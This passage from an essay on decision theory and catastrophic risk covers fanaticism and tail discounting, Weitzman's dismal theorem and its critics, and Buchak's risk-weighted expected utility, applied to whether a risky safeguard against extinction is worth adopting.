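
Tarsney shows that such a person will have circular preferences. To keep the example small, let the benefit be one happy life and the probability 25%. (A sensible threshold would be much lower, but the steps are the same.) A roll of a fair four-sided die determines how many people live happy lives:

| Option | Roll 1 | Roll 2 | Roll 3 | Roll 4 |
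|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Going from A to B adds one life on every roll, but takes away five on a roll of 1. The loss has only a 25% chance, so a person who refuses every long shot prefers B to A. Going from B to C adds one life on every roll, but takes away five on a roll of 2, so they prefer C to B. For the same reason, they prefer D to C and E to D. But A gives five lives for certain and E gives four, so they also prefer A to E, and their preferences form a cycle.

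With a threshold of one in a million, there would be a million equally likely states. Each step would certainly add one life but carry a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,001. Each might look like a reasonable policy because its benefit is definite and its risk negligible, but after a million steps everyone is sure to be worse off.

The argument assumes that any outcome could be at least a little better, that people should prefer a guaranteed better outcome to a guaranteed worse one, and that preferences shouldn't go round in a circle. Tarsney thinks only the last assumption is even possible to doubt. If someone ignores probabilities below $10^{-15}$, the shortest circle may have $10^{15}$ steps, so exploiting them would be hard. Even so, Tarsney considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

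Neither bounded utility nor tail discounting leads to circular preferences, so given the other two assumptions, both must sometimes favour a long shot over a certain benefit. A better formula therefore could not remove their odd implications for small cuts in extinction risk.

Tarsney also describes a rule that does refuse every long shot, but its preferences can form a cycle. Quantile discounting compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst cases to their best, and favours the one that is better at almost every percentile. In the running example, any safeguard with a cost is better at only one percentile in a hundred, where it replaces extinction with a good future. It is worse at all the others, usually just by *c*. So although both rules are meant to ignore small probabilities, at a threshold of 1.5% quantile discounting rejects the safeguard however small its cost,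 while tail discounting accepts it however bad the tyranny.

### Leaving the choice open

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism shouldn't go to the opposite extreme. On the view he calls permissivism, reason doesn't require people either to take long shots or to refuse them. In particular, a person may have no preference between a long shot and a safe bet without thinking they are equally good.

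Someone who has no preference between neighbouring options in the table might drift from A to E and end up with one life fewer for certain. Tarsney avoids this by treating each choice as a commitment. At first, the person's only preference is for A over E. If they swap A for B, they commit themselves to ranking B at least as high as A. After swapping B for C and C for D, they must rank D at least as high as A. Since they prefer A to E, they must then refuse to swap D for E.

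This prevents a guaranteed loss but little else. By the time the person has to stop, they hold D, which has a 75% chance of leaving three lives instead of five. In the version with a million states, they could accept 999,999 small risks before consistency required them to stop, and by then they would be almost certain to lose. Tarsney grants that going this far may be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is obviously irrational. A rule that applies only at the last step gives little protection to a government that keeps accepting small chances of catastrophe.

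### What the rest of the world adds

Tarsney's earlier argument in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) leaves people much less freedom. It starts from the principle that a stochastically dominant option is always better. On its own, this principle places few limits on attitudes to risk. If someone can save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 20, neither option dominates, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save at least two.

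But suppose the person cares about the total value in the world and doesn't know how much there is apart from this choice. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. Suppose also that the person's best guess is the most likely background value, measured in lives, and that each additional life above or below it is 1% less likely than the one before. Then about half the probability lies within 69 lives of the best guess.

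Now pick any target for the total. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the background is exactly one life short of the target. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and the background is anywhere from one to 20 lives short. Call the chance of being exactly one short *q*. If the target is no higher than the best guess, the chance of being two short is 0.99*q*, the chance of being three short is 0.99²*q*, and so on. The chance of being one to 20 short is therefore

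$$q(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots + 0.99^{19}) \approx 18.2q.$$

The gamble pays off 10% of the time, which gives 1.82*q*, more than *q*. The gamble does even better for targets well above the best guess, because a value that falls further short of such a target is closer to the most likely value. The gamble is therefore more likely than the certain option to reach any given target, so it stochastically dominates that option. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance has to take the gamble, even if they are cautious or have a bounded utility function.

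The argument gives out when the probability of winning is too small. Suppose the gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a prize so large that it makes up for any shortfall. For a target no higher than the best guess, the chance of falling short by any amount is

$$q(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = 100q,$$

and a thousandth of that is only 0.1*q*. Saving one life for certain is therefore more likely to reach these targets, however large the prize. With this background, dominance never requires anyone to give up a certain life for a chance of 1% or less. Wider uncertainty lowers that limit. If the background were spread out a billion times as widely, the limit would be one in 100 billion.

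Tarsney proves more general versions of both results. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value always dominates, provided that background values don't become rare too quickly as they get more extreme. But the more that option's advantage depends on tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs, the more background uncertainty is needed. So a person may have to accept many ordinary gambles and still be free to refuse the mugger.

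Dominance probably doesn't settle the running example. The safeguard adds a 1% chance of a total far below anything that was likely without it. Unless the background uncertainty is about as large as the gap between extinction and tyranny, going without the safeguard gives a better chance of avoiding the very lowest totals. Having the safeguard gives a better chance of reaching the high ones, so neither option dominates.

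### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett thinks people can go on ignoring tiny probabilities. The main example is a choice between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research with a one in a billion billion chance of producing $10^{27}$ lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but Barrett finds preferring it so implausible that only a very strong argument could justify doing so. Barrett thinks the existing arguments either work against only some moderate rules or raise equally bad problems for fanatics, who would choose the research.

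One of these is the argument from the devil's tickets, in which each trade slightly lowers the probability of winning but makes the prize much larger. If there is an exact probability below which no prize is large enough to compensate, one of the trades must cross it, and any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but that doesn't prove that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no single trade seems to make the probability negligible, yet a probability of one in a billion billion clearly is.

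Barrett also responds to tail discounting's trouble with small changes in large risks. Suppose there is already a 1% chance that $10^{27}$ people will live happy lives whatever anyone does. That chance is above most discounting thresholds, so a tail discounter now prefers the research, even though its chance of making any difference is still one in a billion billion. Barrett is inclined to apply the discount only to the difference an action makes compared with doing nothing. This rule, which Barrett calls difference-making discounting, favors the charity again, regardless of the background chance.

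However, difference-making discounting then conflicts with stochastic dominance. A difference-making discounter can turn down a gamble even when background uncertainty makes it more likely than the alternative to reach any given total value. Barrett accepts this as a consequence of ignoring things that nobody can affect, so Tarsney's argument about background uncertainty has no force against the view. Tarsney thinks there is never a good reason to choose a dominated option, because it is less likely to reach any given level of value.

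Difference-making discounting can also lead in a circle, as in Barrett's three-step version of Tarsney's example. Someone is sure to receive $1,000,000 and ignores changes in probability of 5% or less. They pay a fee to lower their chance of the million to 95% in return for a certain $50. With that as the new starting point, they pay again to lower it to 90% for another $50. But the 10% difference from the original position is too large to ignore, so they pay a third time to go back.

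Barrett replies that fanatics are no better off, since the St Petersburg game can make them pay any finite amount for nothing. But that game requires infinitely many possible prizes, while this circle requires only three ordinary trades. Bounded utility can avoid both problems, and Barrett rejects it mainly because it gives strange verdicts when utility is near its upper bound. The comparison with fanatics therefore doesn't help much against Tarsney, who isn't defending fanaticism. Barrett and Tarsney mainly disagree about whether it is worse to accept some counterintuitive long shots or to have preferences that can go in a circle.

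For safeguards, difference-making discounting has a further problem. In the running example, the tyranny could come about in two ways:

- The tyranny replaces an extinction. There is then a 1% chance that the safeguard turns extinction into a good future, and a 1% chance that it turns extinction into tyranny. At a threshold of 1.5% both disappear, only the cost is left, and the person rejects the safeguard.
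- The tyranny replaces a good future. There is then a 2% chance that the safeguard turns extinction into a good future, and a 1% chance that it turns a good future into tyranny. Only the chance of tyranny disappears, so the person accepts the safeguard if it is cheap enough.

The overall chances of a good future, extinction and tyranny are the same in both cases, but the person adopts the safeguard only in the case where the tyranny would destroy a future that would otherwise have gone well.

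## Fat-tailed risks and unlimited willingness to pay

The running example assumes known probabilities, but people rarely know how likely the worst outcomes of real threats are. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this ignorance alone can make the expected loss infinite, even for a single planet over about two centuries. He called this result the dismal theorem.

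Whether a risk is fat-tailed depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer as they get worse. Their probability falls extremely fast in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), but slowly in a fat-tailed one, usually in proportion to some power of the size of the event. For example, an event more than three standard deviations above the average has a 0.13% chance under a normal distribution and a 1.5% chance under a common fat-tailed distribution (Conte and Kelly 2021, *Understanding the Improbable*). The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit for more extreme events.

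### The dismal theorem

Let *C* be people's future consumption, meaning all the goods and services they use, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Today's consumption is 1. Economists often assume that utility has constant relative risk aversion:

$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-h}}{1-h}, \qquad \text{so that marginal utility is } C^{-h}.$$

Marginal utility is the value of a little extra consumption, and *h* measures how fast it rises as people get poorer. If *h* is 2, a little extra is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of what it was. When *h* is above 1, utility has an upper limit but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

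Someone deciding how much to give up now for one extra unit of future consumption, guaranteed in every outcome, should look at expected marginal utility. Suppose that the logarithm of *C* has a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If *s* is known, then

$$E[C^{-h}] = e^{-hm + h^2s^2/2}.$$

This is always finite, but it grows very quickly with *s*. With *m* = 0 and *h* = 2, it is 7.4 when *s* is 1, about 3,000 when *s* is 2, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ when *s* is 5.

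Weitzman then supposes that people don't know *s* and must estimate it from *n* observations. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs before they see any data. His prior is proportional to $s^{-k}$, which favours no particular unit of measurement. Each observation makes very large values of *s* less plausible, but only by a factor of about 1/*s*, so after *n* observations the probability density at large *s* still falls only as $s^{-(n+k)}$.

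The density doesn't fall fast enough to offset the growth in expected marginal utility as *s* rises. If *n* + *k* is 30, going from *s* = 5 to *s* = 10 divides the density by about a billion but multiplies expected marginal utility by about $10^{65}$. Averaging expected marginal utility over all possible values of *s* therefore gives infinity, and no finite number of observations changes this. The prediction for the logarithm of consumption is now Student's *t* distribution, which is close to a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.

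The theorem covers many distributions besides the normal, including some where losses would be limited if *s* were known. To keep the answer finite, Weitzman adds a floor, a level of consumption below which people die, and derives it from how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. With *h* = 2 and a life worth a hundred times a person's consumption, which is roughly what studies find, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If survival is worth a thousand times consumption, the floor is 0.1%. He thought the survival of civilization might justify a multiple of about a thousand or more. The exact theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

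### How the floor sets the answer

A simpler version of the argument, similar to one in Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, needs no statistics. Let the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *x* of today's be $x^2$. There is then a 1% chance of falling below a tenth of today's consumption and a 0.01% chance of falling below a hundredth. The probability density is 2*x* and marginal utility is $x^{-h}$, so expected marginal utility is

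$$\int_0^1 2x \cdot x^{-h}\,dx = \int_0^1 2x^{1-h}\,dx.$$

This is finite only if *h* is less than 2. The table shows the results when the calculation leaves out every outcome below some floor.

| *h* | Floor of 1% | Floor of 0.01% | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 18.4 | Infinite |
| 3 | 198 | 19,998 | Infinite |

The floor hardly matters when *h* is 1.5, but it largely determines the answer when *h* is 3. In that case, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.01% makes the answer about a hundred times larger, although the extra outcomes have a combined chance of less than one in 10,000. Treating outcomes below the floor as if they were exactly at it doesn't remove this dependence, since the answers for the two floors become 298 and 29,998.

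Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, calls this strong tail dominance. He illustrates it with a city deciding how far from a fault line to allow building. The city might plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. Normally the safe distance levels off as the city considers rarer earthquakes, but under strong tail dominance it keeps growing, so there is no best distance.

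The simple case gives a finite answer for people who are cautious but not too cautious, while Weitzman's theorem gives infinity for any *h* above zero. They differ because his fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total losses much more likely.

### Whether zero consumption is infinitely bad

Nordhaus's main objection is to the utility function. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost 10 trillion dollars. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend the money even if the chance of a collision is $10^{-20}$, or $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. This is negative fanaticism again, but the unlimited loss comes from a standard economic formula instead of a vast future.

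Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of this critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that the infinity is easy to remove by limiting utility or cutting off the tail. But the answer then depends on where the limit is, as it does in the table. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he calls the infinite result absurd but keeps it as a warning that people who analyse a possible catastrophe can't ignore the tail just because they know little about it.

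Not every limit on utility causes this trouble. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) recommends a utility function whose relative risk aversion shrinks to zero as consumption does. In the simple case, this amounts to replacing $x^{-h}$ with $(v + x)^{-h}$, where *v* is a positive number. With *h* = 3, expected marginal utility divided by today's marginal utility is exactly 1 + 1/*v*. This ratio is 2 if *v* is 1 and 1.5 if *v* is 2, so the choice between such values hardly matters. But if *v* is 0.0001, the ratio is 10,001 and the old problem is back. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of the corresponding parameter are far above 1, while others are negative, which would bring back the infinity.

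Millner also thinks economists have asked too narrow a question. Even if each person's utility has a floor, the total across a population may not, because a very small number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. A survey of what typical people would pay to avoid a catastrophe could miss them. This result depends on there being people whose risk aversion has no upper limit, so it is open to much the same objection as the dismal theorem.

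His point about population seems more important. When consumption falls to almost nothing, most people die, but Weitzman's formula leaves out the number of people alive. It makes sense only if the average utility of whoever exists is all that matters. Millner prefers to add up, for each person alive, the amount by which their utility exceeds some fixed level. Catastrophes then count for less, because fewer people live through them. Extinction adds nothing to this sum, just as its value is 0 in the running example. Only outcomes in which many people survive in extreme misery could still be bad without limit, and these are closer to permanent tyranny than to extinction.

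### Whether people can save for the worst case

McKitrick raises two objections in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*. First, Weitzman measures growth by the logarithm of consumption, which is close to the percentage change only when the change is small. For a 95% loss, the logarithm gives about −300%. McKitrick instead uses the percentage change itself and assumes that every value between a worst and a best case is equally likely. With *h* = 2, a best case of 50% growth and a discount rate of 2.3% a year for two centuries, he finds that people would give up 0.9% of current consumption to insure against a worst case of a 25% loss, and 13.3% if the worst case is a 95% loss.

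But the logarithm doesn't cause the problem. Weitzman defines his variable as the logarithm of consumption, so the logarithm isn't an approximation. McKitrick's figures are finite because he chose a worst case at which his distribution stops. If the worst case is a 99.9% loss, his formula gives more than 600% of current consumption, so his answer depends on the cut-off just as Weitzman's does.

McKitrick's other objection is stronger. The price of insurance becomes infinite only if consumption might fall to zero and nobody can move any wealth into the future. But if nobody can move wealth into the future, nobody can buy insurance, and the amount people would pay for it is zero. If people can move wealth, future consumption never reaches zero, so the price is finite.

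The simple case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that people can safely store a fraction *a* of today's consumption. With *h* = 3, expected marginal utility becomes

$$\int_0^1 \frac{2x}{(x+a)^3}\,dx = \frac{1}{a(1+a)^2}.$$

Willingness to pay is infinite if people store nothing, 98 if they store 1%, and 8.3 if they store 10%. People who care equally about the present and the future would store about 26%, because storing more would hurt them today more than it would help them later. So infinite willingness to pay only means that they should store something. Conte and Kelly describe a more general result by the economist Larry Karp, who shows that if safe transfers are possible, society would never transfer more than half of its consumption.

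Millner replies that nobody can make a safe transfer across a climate catastrophe. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. Suppose that the probability density of a large temperature rise *T* falls as $T^{-g}$, and that consumption at high temperatures falls as $T^{-d}$. Expected utility is then finite only if

$$g > 1 + d(h-1).$$

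A simple climate model gives *g* = 2, and a widely used economic model has *d* = 2. *h* must then be below 1.5, but Weitzman considers *h* = 2 plausible. If a policy can raise *g* enough, society should spend at least enough to do so. If no policy can, expected utility is minus infinity whatever society does.

That last case doesn't seem to support spending more. If every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, expected utility gives no reason to prefer a strict one to a lax one. Nordhaus makes a related point when he notes that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, for instance, those asteroids shouldn't affect which policy people choose, however bad the impacts would be.

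### Where fat tails occur

Weitzman's fat tail comes partly from his choice of prior. Millner points out that another standard method gives an exponential prior, under which large values of *s* become implausible much faster. But the calculation above would still diverge, because with *h* = 2, expected marginal utility grows as $e^{2s^2}$, which is faster than the exponential prior falls.

The evidence of fat tails is better for some natural disasters. Conte and Kelly's survey lists hurricane damage, floods, volcanic eruptions, landslides, wildfires and the sizes of near-Earth asteroids. They fitted a normal distribution to hurricane damage in the United States, which implied that only 1% of storms should cause more than $31.1 billion in damage, but three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did. Hurricane strength seems to be thin-tailed, though. The record low pressure, set in 2015, beat the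 previous record by only about 1%. Damage probably has a fatter tail because it also depends on how many people live in the storm's path, and city sizes are fat-tailed.

Feedbacks could give climate change a fat tail. Warming melts ice, for example, and the darker surface then absorbs more sunlight. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause 1.2°C of warming by itself, feedbacks of total strength *f* raise this to 1.2/(1 − *f*). That gives 3°C at *f* = 0.6, 6°C at 0.8 and 12°C at 0.9. Modest uncertainty about *f* therefore causes great uncertainty about how high temperatures could go.

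Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he admitted were extremely crude guesses. They include slow feedbacks, such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost, which the usual measure of climate sensitivity leaves out. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 5°C as the top of its "very likely" range for the usual measure, though with less confidence than it had in the bottom.

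The theorem depends on the tail of consumption, about which there is very little evidence. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. He estimated that the chance of falling below a fraction *x* shrinks roughly as $x^4$ across all the disasters, but only as about $x^{2.3}$ for the very worst. Taking 3 as a representative exponent, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if *h* were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

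This seems too reassuring. In the simple case the exponent is 2 and the trouble starts at *h* = 2, so with an exponent of 3 it should start at *h* = 3. For the worst disasters it would start at about 2.3, which is close to the usual value of 2. Each disaster also hit a single country, and most of these countries could still trade with the rest of the world or get help from it. In a global catastrophe there would be no outside help.

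Conte and Kelly conclude that nobody has established whether the tail of consumption is fat or thin. More data may not end the dispute. The philosopher Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Weitzman and Nordhaus largely agree about the evidence. Both think that the chance of a civilization-ending climate disaster is very small and that nobody can say how small. Nordhaus takes this as a reason to leave such disasters out of the calculation, while Weitzman includes them for the same reason.

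### When the safeguard has a fat tail too

If Weitzman is right to include fat-tailed risks, we should also include disasters that a safeguard might cause. Weitzman asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed solutions, such as nuclear power or storing carbon under the ocean floor, and says he doesn't know. He also thinks that cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space "has its own fat-tailed problems". According to Conte and Kelly, economists have barely explored what to do about several fat tails at once.

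If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the safeguard, the comparison is infinity minus infinity, which has no answer, just as in the running example when the good future had infinite value. Weitzman suggests that a policymaker torn between a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, much as a homeowner given conflicting advice about fire insurance should lean towards buying it. But this advice also counts against the safeguard, because if there is any chance that a fat-tailed model of its harms is correct, its expected harm is infinite too.

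A floor makes the comparison possible, but which option ranks higher can depend on where the floor is set. In the simple case with *h* = 3, utility is $-1/(2x^2)$. Suppose that a safeguard removes the original risk completely but has a 0.1% chance of failing. If it fails, consumption is equally likely to end up anywhere between zero and today's level. Otherwise, consumption stays at today's level. The table shows the expected loss of utility compared with today, leaving out every outcome below the floor.

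| Floor | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.001% | 11.0 | 50 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

The safeguard looks more than eighty times better than doing nothing if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, but more than four times worse if the floor is 0.001%. The reversal comes from outcomes below 0.01% of today's consumption, which have a probability of one in 100 million without the safeguard and one in 10 million with it. No one has data that could confirm probabilities that small.

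A safeguard that made every level of loss less likely would avoid this problem, because it would stochastically dominate doing nothing. Weitzman treats cuts in carbon emissions as an improvement of this kind. The safeguard in the table makes consumption less likely to fall below any level above 0.1% of today's, but more likely to fall below any level under that, so it does not dominate doing nothing.

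## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Tail discounting gives the very worst outcomes no weight, and expected utility weights them by their probabilities. A cautious person may want to give them more weight than that. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule for doing this, risk-weighted expected utility, which takes into account the person's attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities.

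To apply it, a person orders the outcomes of a prospect from worst to best. They start with the utility of the worst outcome, since they are sure to do at least that well. They then add the improvement from each outcome to the next, multiplied by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. If the utilities in order are $u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_n$, and $P_i$ is the chance of getting outcome *i* or better, the value is

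$$u_1 + r(P_2)(u_2 - u_1) + r(P_3)(u_3 - u_2) + \cdots + r(P_n)(u_n - u_{n-1}).$$

The function *r* rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to 1 at a probability of 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a benefit with a probability of one half gets only a quarter of its full weight, so the person is risk-averse.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes someone who can leave a dull job with a utility of 4 for a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify the move. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² it is worth only

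$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 3.10,$$

so the person stays in the dull job.

### Why this is not diminishing utility

A person can also be cautious because each extra dollar or life counts for less than the one before, but risk-weighting can make someone cautious even when each counts the same. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, but Pettigrew thinks she would be quite rational to choose the first.

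Someone might reply that a person who chooses like that can't really value 100 species more than twice as much as 49. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a puzzle that is harder to explain that way. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and people choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
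| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Under expected utility, no utilities for the prizes can produce both preferences, because tickets 1–89 give the same prize within each pair and the remaining tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. Risk-weighting allows both preferences. Suppose the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for a million dollars and 2 for five million. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A is worth 0.9901 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.02 and D is worth 0.0121. Expected utility can still accommodate these choices if the outcome includes the regret of missing a certain million. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, traces this suggestion to the 1960s.

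Buchak defends the rule by arguing that utilities and probabilities don't determine how people should trade a good worst case against a good best case. She calls concern for the worst case prudence and concern for the best case venturesomeness, and thinks a wide range of trade-offs between them is reasonable. Risk attitudes matter most in one-off choices with a terrible worst case, such as choices about existential catastrophe, because luck averages out over many repeated gambles and people with different attitudes then mostly agree. But Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational, and Buchak responds to them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

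Risk-weighting is a weak defence against fanaticism. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the St Petersburg game is worth just three lives, but its value is infinite again if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on. Pascal's mugger has to promise more than $10^{32}$ happy days instead of $10^{16}$, which is just as easy for him. Tiny chances of enormous harm get about twice as much weight as before, so negative fanaticism becomes slightly stronger.

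### The safeguard under risk aversion

In the running example without the safeguard, the worst outcome is extinction, with a value of 0, and there is a 97% chance of improving on it by 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this is worth $0.97^2 = 0.9409$. With the safeguard, the worst outcome is tyranny at −*t*, if *t* is above zero. There is a 99% chance of doing at least as well as extinction and a 98% chance of a good future, so the value is

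$$-t + 0.99^2 t + 0.98^2 - c = 0.9604 - 0.0199t - c.$$

The safeguard is worth having if *c* is below 0.0195 − 0.0199*t*. The table shows the largest acceptable loss under each rule, as a share of the good future.

| *t* | Expected value | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.96% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.04% |

At *t* = 0 the acceptable loss almost doubles, but the level of *t* at which a free safeguard stops being worthwhile falls only from 1 to 0.98.

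The reason is that both catastrophes are in the worst 3% of cases. Near *p* = 1, *p*² rises about twice as fast as *p*, so each percentage point of catastrophe counts roughly twice as much as it would against a loss that occurs in every outcome. The percentage point that moves from extinction to a good future has a weight of 0.0195, and the percentage point of tyranny has a weight of 0.0199. Risk aversion therefore gives people a reason to spend more on a safe safeguard, but it gives them very little help in deciding whether a dangerous one is better than none.

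This depends on a good future being likely. Suppose instead that its chance is 50% without the safeguard and 51% with it, and that the safeguard still adds a 1% chance of tyranny. The extra percentage point now has a weight of only $0.51^2 - 0.50^2 = 0.0101$, while the weight of tyranny is unchanged. A free safeguard is then worthwhile only if *t* is below about 0.51. A risk-averse person who is pessimistic about the future should be much more worried about the safeguard's failure.

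### Caution on behalf of others

If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, someone deciding for the whole world needs to know which one to use. Buchak's answer begins with an acquaintance whose shoulder injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do little good and no harm. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance unless they know that he would take the risk.

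Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, turns this into a general principle. When we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. They then can't reasonably complain that we took too great a risk on their behalf. Since we don't know the attitudes of future people, decisions that mostly affect them should be very cautious.

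Someone who ends up in a good outcome might object that a bolder decision would have made it even better. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this complaint should count for less than one from someone in a bad outcome, but thinks it does in ordinary life. For example, a driver with broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but doesn't need it to repair the belts first and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

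She also thinks a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possibilities at most roughly five times the weight of the better half. This rules out maximin, which considers only the worst possible outcome. If *r*(*p*) is a power of *p*, her limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

In her climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster with a utility of −10,000 and otherwise a utility of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the utility of the other outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With an exponent of 2.5, the values are about −764 and −248, so limiting emissions is clearly better.

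In this example, however, the precaution can't cause a disaster. Buchak wants every harm from a precaution to count, which matters a lot for a safeguard that can itself fail. At an exponent of 2.6, the acceptable loss in the running example rises to about 2.5% at *t* = 0, but even a safeguard that requires no loss is acceptable only if *t* is below about 0.97. Being cautious for future people means being cautious about tyranny as well as extinction. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) was still working out the details of the general principle, which connects risks taken for another person with the distribution of benefits and burdens among people.

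### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew points out that survival is itself a gamble. He compares doing nothing with donating to one of two imaginary charities. One lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount by working for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. He measures utility in years of extremely happy human life.

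| Outcome | Utility | Chance if nobody donates |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling future | $10^{11}$ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^4$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable future | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

Both long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. In the miserable one, a small oligarchy might have enslaved almost everyone, which is close to permanent tyranny with *t* = 1. When a donation changes the chance of extinction, the chances of the other three outcomes change in proportion.

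Under expected utility, preventing extinction is easily the best option. It gains about a billion happy years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With $r(p) = p^{1.5}$ the order reverses, and the charity that hastens extinction comes first. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. An exponent of 1.5 represents only moderate risk aversion, since the birdwatcher would still prefer an even chance of 100 species to a guarantee of 35.

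The argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory gives when people apply it to moral values.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. People should use their own attitude to risk, if it is reasonable. In a stronger version, they should combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious.
4. With the actual probabilities and values, risk-averse attitudes favour hastening extinction.

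The conclusion applies only to risk-averse people under the first version of the third premise, but the stronger version extends it to everyone, since most people seem to be risk-averse and future people probably will be too. Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is the most urgent priority, and not as an argument for hastening extinction. In the 2022 version of the paper, he says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

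### An odd result of the decision rule

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, show that the second premise has a strange consequence. Suppose the civilizations on two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, with a utility of 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, at −100 each. An extinct planet has a utility of 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet.

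Humanity could end itself now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and end civilization there too. There is a 50% chance that it can. Under risk-weighting, waiting has a value of −15.5, compared with −2 for extinction now, even though waiting seems better because it might prevent a second unacceptable gamble. The possible middle outcome, in which both planets are extinct, reduces the weight on the other planet's utopia more than the weight on its dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory. It does at least make risk-weighting look less like ordinary prudence, because here the theory penalizes a chance to gain a useful ability.

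### Whose attitude to risk should count

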